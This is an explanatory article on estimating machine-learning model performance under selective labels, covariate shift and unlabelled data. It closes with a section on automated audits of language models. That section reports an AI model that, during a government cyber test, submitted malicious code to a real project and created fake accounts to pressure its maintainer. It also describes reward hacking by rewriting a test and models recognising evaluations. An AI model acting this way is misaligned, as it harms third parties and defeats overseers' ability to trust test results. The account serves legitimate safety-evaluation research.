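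Judges' extra information also seems to have been less useful than the objection supposes. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the judges, using only the recorded features. Releasing defendants in the order of its predictions gave better results than the judges' real decisions, so whatever else influenced the judges apparently made their decisions worse on average. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did so, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most overrides were no better than random. The other 10% may have known something useful, and neither study shows that loan officers or doctors use what they see as poorly.

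Outcomes can be missing for reasons other than the judge's view of the risk. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a judge may set bail that the defendant can't pay, so some outcomes are missing because the defendant is poor. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that the law may rule out bail for some defendants. It proposes assuming that people whom experts consistently refuse would have turned out badly. This fills in the missing labels, but a model tested on them can never show that the experts were wrong about those people. Without some assumption of this kind, the data may give only a range of possible values. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges for cases where judges see information that the data don't contain.

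### Weighting clicks by their probability

A program that chooses adverts can produce better data than a judge because it can choose partly at random and record the probability of each choice. No hidden information then influences who sees which advert. Off-policy evaluation uses the logs of one policy (a rule for choosing what to show) to estimate how another policy would have performed.

The basic method is inverse propensity scoring, where the propensity is the probability with which the old policy made its choice. In the form given by Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, the estimate for a new policy π is

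V = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ · 1[π(xᵢ) = aᵢ] / pᵢ

Here n is the number of visits, and rᵢ is 1 if visitor i clicked and 0 otherwise. The old policy showed advert aᵢ with probability pᵢ, and π(xᵢ) is the advert the new policy would show to a visitor with features xᵢ. The term 1[π(xᵢ) = aᵢ] is 1 if the two adverts are the same and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that in 1,000 visits the old system showed advert B with probability 0.2, so 200 times, and B got 10 clicks. Each click counts as 1/0.2 = 5 clicks, so the estimated click rate if B were always shown is 50/1,000 = 5%.

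Dividing 10 clicks by 200 displays gives the same answer, because the probability was the same for everyone. The formula is needed when the old system favoured some visitors. Suppose it showed B to 400 of 500 sports fans (probability 0.8), who clicked 40 times, and to 50 of 500 other visitors (probability 0.1), who clicked once. The raw click rate is 41/450, or 9.1%. The weighted estimate is (40/0.8 + 1/0.1)/1,000 = 6%, which is correct because fans click 10% of the time, other visitors click 2% of the time, and the two groups are the same size.

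### Small probabilities and zeros

Suppose instead that the old system showed B with a probability of only 0.01. In 1,000 visits, B appears about ten times. Each click is weighted by 1/0.01, or 100, so it adds 100/1,000, or 10 percentage points, to the estimate. If the true click rate is 5%, the estimate will be 0% about 61% of the time, 10% about 30% of the time, and 20% or more the rest of the time. These estimates average 5%, but each one is off by at least 5 points. Their standard deviation is about 7 points, compared with 1.6 points when the probability is 0.2. Matching that precision would require 20 times as many visits.

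The method fails completely when the probability of showing B is zero. The logs then contain no clicks on B, so the estimate is 0% however popular B would have been. Zero probabilities are normal in online advertising auctions, where the advert with the highest score always wins. Yeom, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Determinism*, show that a new policy can then never appear better than the old one, because visits on which the two policies agree count as recorded and all the others count as visits without a click.

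Yeom and colleagues, who mostly work at the South Korean internet company Naver, replaced the missing probabilities with estimates, based on past scores, of an advert's chance of winning an auction. An advert with a given score wins some auctions and loses others because the competing adverts vary. They calculated the weights from these estimates. The estimates could mislead if competition is strongest for the visitors who click most, and Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their version ignores the features of visitors and adverts.

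In a simulation with six new bidding strategies, the plain inverse-propensity estimate of the change in click rate was typically off by 356 percentage points. Dividing by the sum of the weights and capping the largest 1% of them reduced the error to 4.9 points. Every estimator correctly predicted that the new strategies would get more clicks than the old one, but this was an easy test because all six strategies did.

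The team also compared its estimates with a two-week A/B test, a live experiment that splits traffic at random between two systems. The estimates had the right sign on 13 of 14 days, against 11 for a simpler way of estimating the chances of winning. That two-day difference could easily be luck, and the typical error was almost the same size for both methods.

### Doubly robust estimates

Another approach is to train a model q(x, a) that predicts the click rate of advert a for a visitor with features x, and average its predictions for the adverts that the new policy would choose. This direct method needs no probabilities and gives stable estimates, but any systematic error in the model goes straight into the result. A doubly robust estimate starts from the model's prediction and uses the logged clicks to correct it:

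V = (1/n) × Σ { q(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) + 1[π(xᵢ) = aᵢ] · (rᵢ − q(xᵢ, aᵢ)) / pᵢ }

In the earlier example, B received 10 clicks in 200 displays. If a model predicts a click rate of 4% for every visitor, its predictions imply 8 clicks in those displays, 2 fewer than there were. The correction is 2/0.2/1,000 = 0.01, or 1 percentage point, so the estimate is 4% + 1% = 5%. A much worse model that predicts 10% implies 20 clicks, 10 more than there were. The correction is −10/0.2/1,000 = −0.05, or −5 percentage points, and the estimate is again 5%.

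The doubly robust estimate is also correct if the model is right and the recorded probabilities are wrong. If someone recorded the probability as 0.1 instead of 0.2, inverse propensity scoring would give 10/0.1/1,000 = 10%. But a model that correctly predicts a 5% click rate predicts the same 10 clicks that occurred, so the correction is zero whatever the weight, and the doubly robust estimate stays at 5%.

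Dudík and colleagues show that when the model and the recorded probabilities are both slightly wrong, the bias in the estimate is the average of Δ × δ. Here Δ is the model's error, and δ = 1 − p/p̂ measures how far the recorded probability p̂ is from the true probability p. If the model is off by 1 point and δ is 0.1, the estimate is off by only 0.1 points.

The estimate remains noisy when an advert is rarely shown and rarely clicked. If an advert is shown with probability 0.01 and 5% of the visitors who see it click, even a perfect model lowers the variance by only about 5%, because nobody can predict which of those visitors will click. A single click still moves the estimate by 9.5 percentage points.

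### A test on a fashion website

*Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) released data for checking such estimates against real results. For a week in 2019, the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN chose at random between two policies for recommending clothes. One picked items at random, and the other favoured items that had attracted clicks. Across all clothes, the random policy had a click rate of 0.35% and the other 0.50%. Saito and colleagues used the second policy's logs to estimate the random policy's click rate, then compared the estimates with its actual rate.

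| Method | Typical error with 10,000 records (points) | Typical error with 300,000 records (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity | 0.190 | 0.049 |
| Direct method | 0.080 | 0.103 |
| Doubly robust | 0.120 | 0.048 |
| Doubly robust, large weights reduced | 0.077 | 0.032 |

The two policies differ by 0.15 points, so with 10,000 records the inverse-propensity estimate is too inaccurate to tell them apart reliably. More data helped every method except the direct one, whose error probably came mostly from systematic mistakes in the model. On the larger sample, the ordinary doubly robust estimate was hardly more accurate than inverse propensity scoring, as expected when clicks are this rare.

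The best method also depended on the amount of data. In both the men's and the women's clothing data, the direct method was most accurate with 10,000 records, but the version with reduced weights was most accurate with 300,000. A company that has not run the new policy can't check which method is best for its own logs. The data also cover only two policies, which leaves few comparisons on which to base a general rule.

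For these reasons, companies mostly use these estimates to decide which systems to test live, according to *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026). Naver does this too, and in 2025 it rejected one candidate for live testing because its estimate was low. Such screening saves money but creates selective labels again, because Naver will never learn whether the rejected candidate would have done well.

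### Missing outcomes at a new hospital

A hospital that wants to adopt a model from elsewhere may face selective labels and covariate shift together. Doctors at the old hospital tested only some patients for the condition that the model predicts, and the new hospital has a different mix of patients and no test results yet. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, show how to estimate the model's average error at the new hospital under four assumptions:

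1. At the old hospital, among patients with the same recorded features, the decision to test was unrelated to the outcome.
2. Patients with the same features have the same risk at both hospitals.
3. Every kind of patient at the old hospital had at least some minimum chance of a test.
4. There is a limit to how many times more common any kind of patient is at the new hospital than at the old one.

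The average error at the new hospital then equals the average, over all patients at the old one, of

[pₜ(x)/pₛ(x)] × [D/e(x)] × L

The first factor is the covariate-shift weight. In the second factor, D is 1 for tested patients and 0 for the rest, and e(x) is the probability that a patient with features x gets a test. L is the model's error on that patient.

For example, suppose people over 80 make up 10% of the old hospital's patients and 30% of the new one's. The old hospital tests a quarter of them and half of its younger patients. Each tested older patient counts (0.3/0.1) × (1/0.25) = 12 times, and each tested younger patient counts (0.7/0.9) × (1/0.5) ≈ 1.56 times. Of 1,000 patients at the old hospital, 25 older and 450 younger ones have results. If the model's average error is 0.3 for older patients and 0.1 for younger ones, the plain average over tested patients is 0.11. The weighted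 estimate is (25 × 12 × 0.3 + 450 × 1.56 × 0.1)/1,000 ≈ 0.16. Correcting for the missing tests but not for the change in age would give 0.12.

Ulichney and Coston use a doubly robust version of this formula, which adds a model that predicts L from the patient's features. They tried it on eICU, a database of over 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units. The old hospital was typical, and the three new ones had patients who differed in age or ethnicity.

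In the first experiment, the patients were real but the outcomes and testing decisions were simulated, so the true error was known. Older patients had a higher risk and were less likely to have a label. The new estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals, but its advantage in overall accuracy, which also depends on random variation, was less clear. At one hospital, a method that corrects only for covariate shift was about as accurate. At another, a method that corrects only for selective labels was. At the third, the results were too uncertain to rank the methods.

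Ulichney and Coston also violated each assumption in turn on artificial data. Their estimator performed well when some kinds of patient rarely had labels or when the two populations overlapped less. It became increasingly biased when a hidden variable affected both testing and outcomes, or when patients with the same features had different risks at the two hospitals. These last two conditions violate the first two assumptions, which cannot be tested with the available data.

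The last experiment used real results from four laboratory tests, including troponin, a protein that signals heart damage. The methods' error estimates sometimes differed considerably. For one heart-failure marker, correcting only for selective labels gave a much lower estimate at two of the new hospitals than correcting for both problems. But the outcomes of untested patients are unknown, so the experiment can't show which estimate was right.

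The first assumption is doubtful here. Doctors order a troponin test when a patient's symptoms worry them, but the model's features were demographics, admission details and the type of unit. Untested patients are probably healthier than tested ones with the same features, much as the refused loan applicants were worse risks than their records suggested. Ulichney and Coston acknowledge that unmeasured severity could influence testing. A hospital could measure the effect by testing a random sample of the patients its doctors would otherwise leave untested, which is much easier to justify than releasing defendants at random.

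## Estimating accuracy when the new data has no labels

A model's answers to new inputs are often available long before anyone knows the right answers. Many methods try to estimate the model's accuracy from its answers alone. Unlabelled data are always consistent with more than one accuracy, so each method has to assume something about the shift, and its usefulness depends on how often real shifts satisfy that assumption. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods on 29 shifted data sets with 1,444 trained models. The data sets had labels, which the methods did not use, so the team could compare each estimate with the model's true accuracy.

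### Confidence as a guide to accuracy

A classifier usually gives each possible label a score, with the scores adding up to 1, and its confidence is the highest score. The simplest estimate of accuracy on new data is the model's average confidence on that data, but this tends to be too high because models are often overconfident on unfamiliar data. Another method, difference of confidences, takes the model's accuracy on validation data (labelled examples held back from training) and subtracts the drop in average confidence from the validation data to the new data. Suppose a model is right on 90% of its validation data, and its average confidence is 95% on that data and 85% on the new data. The first method estimates an accuracy of 85% on the new data. The second subtracts the 10-point drop in confidence from 90% and estimates 80%.

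Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, counts unconfident answers instead. For the same model it works as follows:

1. Find the error rate on the validation data, which is 10%.
2. Set a threshold so that 10% of the validation examples have a confidence below it.
3. Find the share of new examples below that threshold. If it is 27%, the estimated accuracy is 73%.

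The examples below the threshold need not be the ones the model gets wrong. Some are correct answers given with low confidence, and some errors lie above the threshold. On the validation data these two groups are the same size, because of how the threshold was chosen. In general,

error rate = share below the threshold + confident errors − unconfident correct answers

The estimate is right on new data only if the last two terms still cancel. Suppose 27% of the new examples fall below the threshold, 20% are confident errors, and 5% are unconfident correct answers. The error rate is then 27 + 20 − 5 = 42%, so the accuracy is 58% instead of the estimated 73%.

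In Garg and colleagues' tests, the best version of ATC was off by less than 1 point on average for newly collected ImageNet pictures and by about 3 points for satellite images from other years and regions. When the new pictures belonged to the same classes but showed subtypes absent from the training data, it was off by 7 to 18 points on average, while average confidence was off by 22 to 30 points.

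### Agreement between models

Nobody needs labels to count how often two models give the same answer. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured this agreement for many pairs of neural networks, on both familiar and shifted data. Where the networks' accuracies followed a straight line, the agreements did too, and the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept. An evaluator can therefore fit the line to the agreements and use it to convert old accuracy into new accuracy:

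Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage to the probit scale. For ImageNetV2, the agreements gave a = 0.972 and b = −0.274. A network that scores 80% on ImageNet has a probit value of 0.842, so its estimated value on the new images is 0.972 × 0.842 − 0.274 = 0.544, which corresponds to an accuracy of 70.7%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 68.7%.

The method needs several networks, although snapshots saved while training a single network also gave fairly good estimates. It does not work for other kinds of model, such as random forests, whose agreement and accuracy lines differ. Baek and colleagues leave open the question of why the lines match for neural networks.

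Users can check whether the agreements form a line before they trust the estimate. On Camelyon17, the tissue images from several hospitals, the line accounted for only 23% of the variation in agreement and 26% of the variation in accuracy. The estimates there were off by 5.5 points on average, compared with about 2 points or less on most data sets where the line fitted well. The check can still pass when the estimate is wrong, because a change in only the correct labels does not affect how often models agree.

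### Assuming the old label frequencies

Optimal transport is a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Lu, Qin and colleagues used it to deal with overconfidence in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (2023). Their method, COT, assigns a label to every new example so that each label is as frequent as in the old data. Each assignment carries a penalty of 1 minus the model's score for that label. COT chooses the assignments with the lowest total penalty, and the average penalty is the estimated error rate.

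Suppose half the patients in the old data were ill. Out of ten new patients, the model labels eight healthy and two ill, each with 90% confidence. Average confidence implies an error rate of 10%. COT assumes that half the new patients are ill too, so it relabels three of the eight "healthy" patients as ill. It counts each of those three as 0.9 of an error and each of the other seven as 0.1, which gives an estimated error rate of (3 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.1)/10 = 34%.

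If half the new patients are ill, the model must be wrong about at least three of them, so an error estimate of 34% is much more plausible than one of 10%. But if the disease has become rarer and only two are ill, COT may greatly overestimate the error. Lu and colleagues state that COT assumes label frequencies stay similar, and argue that this holds under most natural shifts.

A variant, COTT, counts the examples whose cost exceeds a threshold set on validation data, much as ATC does with confidence. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) also uses the training label frequencies as a reference, and most of its estimates of radar detectors' error rates were within 10 points of the true values.

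### Results on 29 data sets

Yu and colleagues judged each method by how well it ranked models on the same test data, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if the estimated order matches the true one, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed. The last three rows of the table are for subgroups in which a spurious correlation from the training data is misleading.

| New data | ATC | Agreement | COTT |
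|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with added distortions | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.986 |
| ObjectNet | 0.794 | 0.973 | 0.845 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places (iWildCam) | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.618 |
| Tissue from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.296 | −0.637 | 0.668 |
| Waterbirds pictured on land (Waterbirds) | 0.219 | 0.473 | −0.883 |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.392 | 0.162 | −0.825 |
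| Women who are ill (CheXpert chest X-rays) | 0.052 | −0.530 | −0.853 |

On distorted CIFAR-10 images, nine of the ten methods had correlations above 0.7. Earlier studies had mostly tested estimation methods on such distortions, which made the methods look more reliable than they are. On each of the three subgroups, at most one method exceeded 0.7, and it was not always the same one, so a user without labels could not have known which to choose. Difference of confidences reached 0.825 on Waterbirds but −0.752 on CheXpert. The only method above 0.7 on CheXpert, at 0.782, measures how widely a model separates its predicted classes. It scored −0.850 when models had to classify online comments as toxic or not.

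### Confident mistakes

Yu and colleagues suggest that models are overconfident about these subgroups. In CelebA's training photographs, most blond people are women and most men have dark hair, so a model can learn to treat a man's face as evidence against blond hair and then be confidently wrong about blond men. Suppose model A relies heavily on this shortcut and model B relies on it less. On photographs of blond men, A is often wrong but more confident than B, so ATC would rank A above B even though B is right more often.

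Agreement between models has a similar weakness. Two models that both use the shortcut will label a blond man as not blond, and their agreement will make them look accurate.

COTT fails for a simpler reason. It assumes the old mix of ill and healthy people, but everyone in the CheXpert subgroup is ill. A perfect model would call them all ill, and COTT would count many of those correct answers as errors. A worse model that called some of them healthy would fit the assumed mix better. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair to COT and COTT, because both methods assume that label frequencies change little.

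To test the effect of spurious correlations, the team also divided PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, by category. These groups also have only one correct label each, but no strong spurious correlation. ATC's correlations were between 0.74 and 0.88, and Agreement's between 0.68 and 0.92, so having only one correct label is not enough to make these two methods fail. But PACS differs from CheXpert in many other ways. A more convincing test would keep the X-rays fixed and retrain the models on data in which sex and illness were unrelated.

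The subgroup results also rest on only 30 models per subgroup, which combine two network designs, three kinds of initial training and five random starting points. Models that differ only in their random starting point may behave similarly, so the exact correlations depend heavily on six combinations of design and initial training. ATC's correlation of 0.052 shows that its ranking was not useful for these models, but another set of models could give a clearly positive or negative correlation.

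ATC can work despite a spurious correlation. Garg and colleagues prove this for a simple model where only the strength of the correlation changes. For example, suppose a classifier adds up points of evidence. The animal contributes 1 to 5 points towards the right answer, with every amount equally likely, and the ground contributes 4 points towards the animal that usually stands on it. The size of the total determines the confidence.

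On the usual ground, the total is always at least 5 points in favour of the right answer. On unusual ground, the ground's 4 points count against the right answer, so the model is wrong whenever the animal contributes less than 4 points, which is 75% of the time. If 10% of the old pictures have unusual ground, the error rate is 7.5%, and ATC sets its threshold at a total of 2 points in either direction. The pictures that fall below this threshold are those with unusual ground in which the animal contributes 2 to 5 points, and they also make up 75% of the pictures with unusual ground. If 90% of the new pictures have unusual ground, both the error rate and ATC's estimate of it rise to 67.5%.

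Now suppose the animals are also harder to see, so they contribute only 1 to 3 points. The model is wrong on every picture with unusual ground, but only half of these pictures fall below the threshold. The true error rate is 90%, while ATC's estimate is 45%. ATC can therefore handle a change in how common the misleading pictures are, but it may fail if the pictures themselves also change.

### A correct ranking with wrong numbers

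A high rank correlation helps in choosing between models, but it does not show that any of them is good enough to use. If three models are 60%, 50% and 40% accurate and a method estimates 95%, 90% and 85%, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, even though the estimates are 35 to 45 points too high.

ATC ranked models almost perfectly on distorted CIFAR-10 images in ODP-Bench, but *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that its accuracy estimates on distorted CIFAR-10 images were off by about 14 points on average. Garg and colleagues had found errors of about 4 points. The newer study included models saved at different stages of training, which may explain much of the difference. Baek and colleagues had also found ATC less accurate for weak models, the ones for which a warning is most useful.

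### Inactive users or missing records

Once a model is in use, its operators want to know whether it still works and, if not, what to fix. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service (churn). The model makes each prediction a week before the subscription expires, and the correct answer arrives 37 days later.

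One input is how much each user has listened recently. A program calculates this by matching the identifiers in a table of users with those in a log of listening events. If the identifiers stop matching, the program fills in zero. Recorded activity then falls, just as it would if people had stopped listening.

Suppose a model predicts that users with no recorded activity will leave and everyone else will stay. The share of users with no recorded activity then rises from 10% to 30%.

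| Out of 1,000 users | Old data | New data if users became inactive | New data if the join failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded activity, leaves (model right) | 60 | 180 | 70 |
| No recorded activity, stays (model wrong) | 40 | 120 | 230 |
| Some recorded activity, leaves (model wrong) | 45 | 35 | 35 |
| Some recorded activity, stays (model right) | 855 | 665 | 665 |
| Errors | 85 | 155 | 265 |

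Importance weighting gives the result in the third column whatever the cause. It counts the inactive users in the old data three times as heavily and assumes that such users still leave 60% of the time. That assumption is wrong if the join failed, because most of the users who now show zero activity are still listening.

Leest and colleagues also tested an optimal transport method other than COT. It pairs each new record with an old one, keeping the total distance between pairs as small as possible, and assumes the old label still applies. The estimated number of people who leave therefore stays at 105, and the method gives the result in the last column whatever the cause. If users really have become inactive, it underestimates how many will leave.

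The team simulated both causes with real subscriber data. For the fall in activity, they sampled less active users more often. For the failed join, they set activity to zero in a random half of the records. They measured performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted leavers who really leave with the share of real leavers the model finds. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score.

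| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate only for the cause it assumes. When both changes occurred, the old F1 score was a better estimate than either method produced, possibly because the two changes partly cancelled each other out.

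Better weights do not solve this problem. In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) propose weights that change the old data as little as possible while matching the new data on selected statistics, such as how often each feature falls into each of ten ranges. They report estimates 30% to 70% better than those of earlier methods on tabular data, but state that no reweighting method can be expected to work if the old and new data are incompatible. A failed join makes them incompatible because a zero in the new data no longer means what it meant in the old data.

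### Repeating the fault on old data

Leest and colleagues' remedy is to look for the cause in the records that data pipelines already keep, such as whether each join succeeded. Their test then reproduces both kinds of change on old, labelled data:

1. Compare the pipeline's records for the old and new periods to find what has changed. For example, the share of failed joins may have risen from 0% to 50%.
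2. Introduce the same fault into the old data, by setting activity to zero for a random half of the users. Their labels stay the same.
3. Estimate how the users have changed from information that the fault did not affect, such as age and country, or from users whose join succeeded. Weight the old data to match.
4. Run the model on the altered data and compare its answers with the old labels, using the weights.

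The altered records are counterfactual examples, since they show what the old users' data would have looked like if the fault had occurred then. Engineers can also estimate how much fixing one fault would help by repeating the test with that fault removed.

On the churn data, with simulated missing values on top of natural changes over time, the combined test estimated the F1 score with an average error of 0.068, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting and 0.157 for optimal transport. It also had the lowest error in most other comparisons. On a set of loan data with missing values, however, assuming no change gave a better estimate of F1.

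These experiments favoured the remedy, because the researchers had introduced the faults themselves and specified them for the method. In another experiment with four simultaneous faults, the combined test beat importance weighting on average even when only one of them was specified. The researchers did not test what happens when engineers identify the wrong fault.

A simulated 12-week period shows how engineers might use the test. In week 6, the join for user profiles failed often, but fixing it would have helped little. In week 9, the most valuable repair was correcting the units of the payment data. The combined test identified this repair, but a version that ignored changes in the users estimated that the repair would do slight harm.

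The combined test also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. Performance fell even without the simulated faults, and the share of users who left had almost doubled since the previous week. The cause of the fall is unknown. If users with the same recorded features had become more likely to leave, neither the inputs nor the pipeline's records would have shown it, and the operators would have learned of it only when the labels arrived.

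### Asking another model

Most of the methods in ODP-Bench rely on the tested model or on models trained for the same task, which may share its mistakes. Li and colleagues add a foundation model, one trained on a very broad collection of data. Their method, FRAP, has CLIP or a similar model called SigLIP classify the same pictures. It first rescales the foundation model's scores to match the tested model's as closely as possible, then averages the two sets of scores, with more weight on the more confident model. Each picture gets a value

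s = Σⱼ p(j) × r(j)

where p(j) is the tested model's score for label j and r(j) is the averaged score. As in ATC, the estimated error rate is the share of new pictures whose value falls below a threshold set on validation data.

Suppose the tested model gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%. If CLIP gives the same scores, s = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If CLIP gives "dog" 80%, the averaged scores are about 57% for "cat" and 43% for "dog", so s ≈ 0.9 × 0.57 + 0.1 × 0.43 ≈ 0.56. CLIP's disagreement can therefore move a confident error below the threshold, which ATC could not do.

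Across 18 groups of shifted data, FRAP with CLIP had an average estimation error of 6.53 points, compared with 6.72 for COTT and about 8.5 for ATC. It had the smallest error on six of the 18 groups. On newly collected CIFAR-10 pictures, its error was 2.1 points, compared with 7.0 for the best older method. But on handwritten digits, which CLIP is known to recognize poorly, its error was 12.4 points, compared with 2.0 for difference of confidences.

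In one experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the answers of the foundation model, CLIP, with random ones. The average error rose only to 8.10 points, which is still slightly better than ATC. CLIP's answers therefore lowered the average error by about 1.6 points, and much of the method's accuracy comes from the tested model's own scores and the threshold. Treating CLIP's answers as the correct labels was worse than both versions of the method, with an average error of 10.3 points.

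FRAP still relies on assumptions. Li and colleagues define their task as estimation under covariate shift, and the threshold from the old data still has to suit the new data. CLIP's answers depend only on the pictures, so they cannot reveal a change in the correct labels for the same pictures. FRAP also assumes that the foundation model will often be right where the tested model is confidently wrong. This is plausible for a small model trained on one collection of photographs, but less so if both models have learned the same shortcut. They might both rely on grass to recognize cows, for example, since web pictures also tend to show cows on grass. Li and colleagues did not test FRAP on CheXpert, CelebA or Waterbirds, where the other methods failed worst, so it is unclear whether FRAP helps there.

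### Adding a few labels

Labelling a random sample of the new data avoids these assumptions. If a model is right on 122 of 200 sampled examples, its estimated accuracy is 61%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. This estimate is valid under covariate shift, label shift, concept shift or any mixture of them.

The unlabelled data can then make the estimate more precise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a method called prediction-powered inference, which corrects a cheap estimate with a small labelled sample:

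accuracy = λ × (average of g on the unlabelled data) + average of (Z − λg) on the labelled sample

Z is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and g is a prediction of Z. For ATC, g would be 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. The number λ sets how much weight the predictions get. For any fixed λ, the accuracy estimate is right on average even if g is badly biased.

Suppose ATC estimates 73% accuracy from 10,000 unlabelled examples. On a labelled sample of 200, it predicts 148 correct answers (74%), but only 122 are correct (61%). With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 73 + 61 − 74 = 60%. Unlabelled data alone could not have revealed this 13-point error.

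The gain in precision depends on how well ATC identifies which answers are correct. If it marked 34 wrong answers as correct and 8 correct answers as wrong, the best λ, about 0.6, would reduce the margin of error from 6.8 to about 5.7 points, as much as labelling about 285 examples instead of 200. If g were unrelated to which answers were right, the unlabelled data would not improve precision.

The labelled examples have to come from the new data. Labels from last year's patients cannot correct an estimate for this year's patients if the relation between symptoms and disease has changed. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to labelled and unlabelled data with different mixes of inputs, but the extension again requires the covariate-shift assumption.

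A random sample of 200 will include only about ten members of a group that makes up 5% of patients. An evaluator who suspects that the model is confidently wrong about such a group can label more of its members and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

Churn labels cannot be collected early, because nobody knows who will leave until the 37 days have passed. But an engineer can check immediately whether the recorded inputs are correct. In the example with 1,000 users, 300 have no recorded activity in the new data. If those users became inactive, the raw event log should contain no recent listening for the 300. If the join failed, the log should contain recent listening for 200 of them, so an engineer who checks 20 of the 300 would find it for about 13.

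## Invented scenarios for testing how language models behave when stakes are high

To learn whether a language model would sabotage safety research or resist being replaced, developers invent a situation that gives it the chance and watch what it does, much as engineers simulate crashes to test a car's braking software. They can't wait for real outcomes, as a streaming company can wait 37 days to check its churn predictions, because ordinary use offers few opportunities for such behaviour. Giving a model a real opportunity could cause the harm they want to prevent. Unlike braking software, a language model can work out that a situation is artificial and may act differently as a result.

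The scenarios must also be isolated from the real world. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that its own tests had not been isolated. It had asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's actions affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real harm resulted, but AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

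### How an automated auditor builds a scenario

Many of these tests use Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model, the auditor, tests another, the target. An audit proceeds as follows:

1. A researcher writes a short brief that describes the situation and the behaviour to look for.
2. The auditor writes the target's standing instructions and defines its tools, such as a command for reading files.
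3. The auditor sends messages in the role of the user. When the target uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result, so the files and companies in the scenario need not exist.
4. If the target refuses or becomes suspicious, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try another approach. Each attempt is called a branch.
5. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour.

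One brief, for example, calls for a software project with a real bug and an automatic test that no correct program could pass. The user asks the target model to fix the code without changing the test. If the model rewrites the test anyway, the judge records reward hacking, which means appearing to succeed without doing the task.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built scenarios in which the model being tested works as a research assistant inside an AI company. They varied the research goal, the method, whether the research was on the tested model itself, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. Changing one of these features and keeping the rest produces a counterfactual example, so researchers can see whether that feature affects the model's behaviour. For instance, removing the suggestion that the research would alter the tested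 model made no overall difference to how often models refused to help.

An audit with several branches can be counted in more than one way. If a target's output expresses suspicion in only the first two of three branches, the audit counts as suspicious under the "any branch" rule, not suspicious under the "last branch" rule, and two-thirds suspicious when the branches are averaged. Souly and colleagues report all three figures.

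The auditor has to improvise an entire workplace, and its mistakes can reveal that the scenario is a test. Souly and colleagues saw suspiciously convenient tools, obviously fake tool results and users who behaved unrealistically. Other signs include files that are too tidy, artificial pressure on the target, and tool results that contradict one another.

### Three ways to measure evaluation awareness

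Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already affected the results of behavioural tests.

The simplest measure of whether a model recognizes a test is how often it mentions the possibility without being asked. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned in writing before acting, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 was zero, but this is weak evidence because the researchers could not read its reasoning. The measure also misses any recognition that a model doesn't write down.

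Researchers can ask the model afterwards whether the interaction was a test. The answer is hard to interpret unless they also ask about real interactions, because some models suspect that those are tests too. When researchers at Anthropic asked Sonnet 4.5 to rate transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real), it sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests.

A third method shows a judge two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asks which is more realistic. A generally suspicious judge still has to choose, so suspicion alone doesn't affect the result. But the judge's task is easier than the target's, because the judge has a real transcript for comparison and can read the test to the end, while the target sees one situation and has to act partway through. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist,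 Guan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats unprompted remarks as a lower bound on awareness and the paired comparison as probably closer to an upper bound.

### Real materials for invented coding sessions

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, turned the paired comparison into a score:

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge picks the test as more realistic ÷ all pairs

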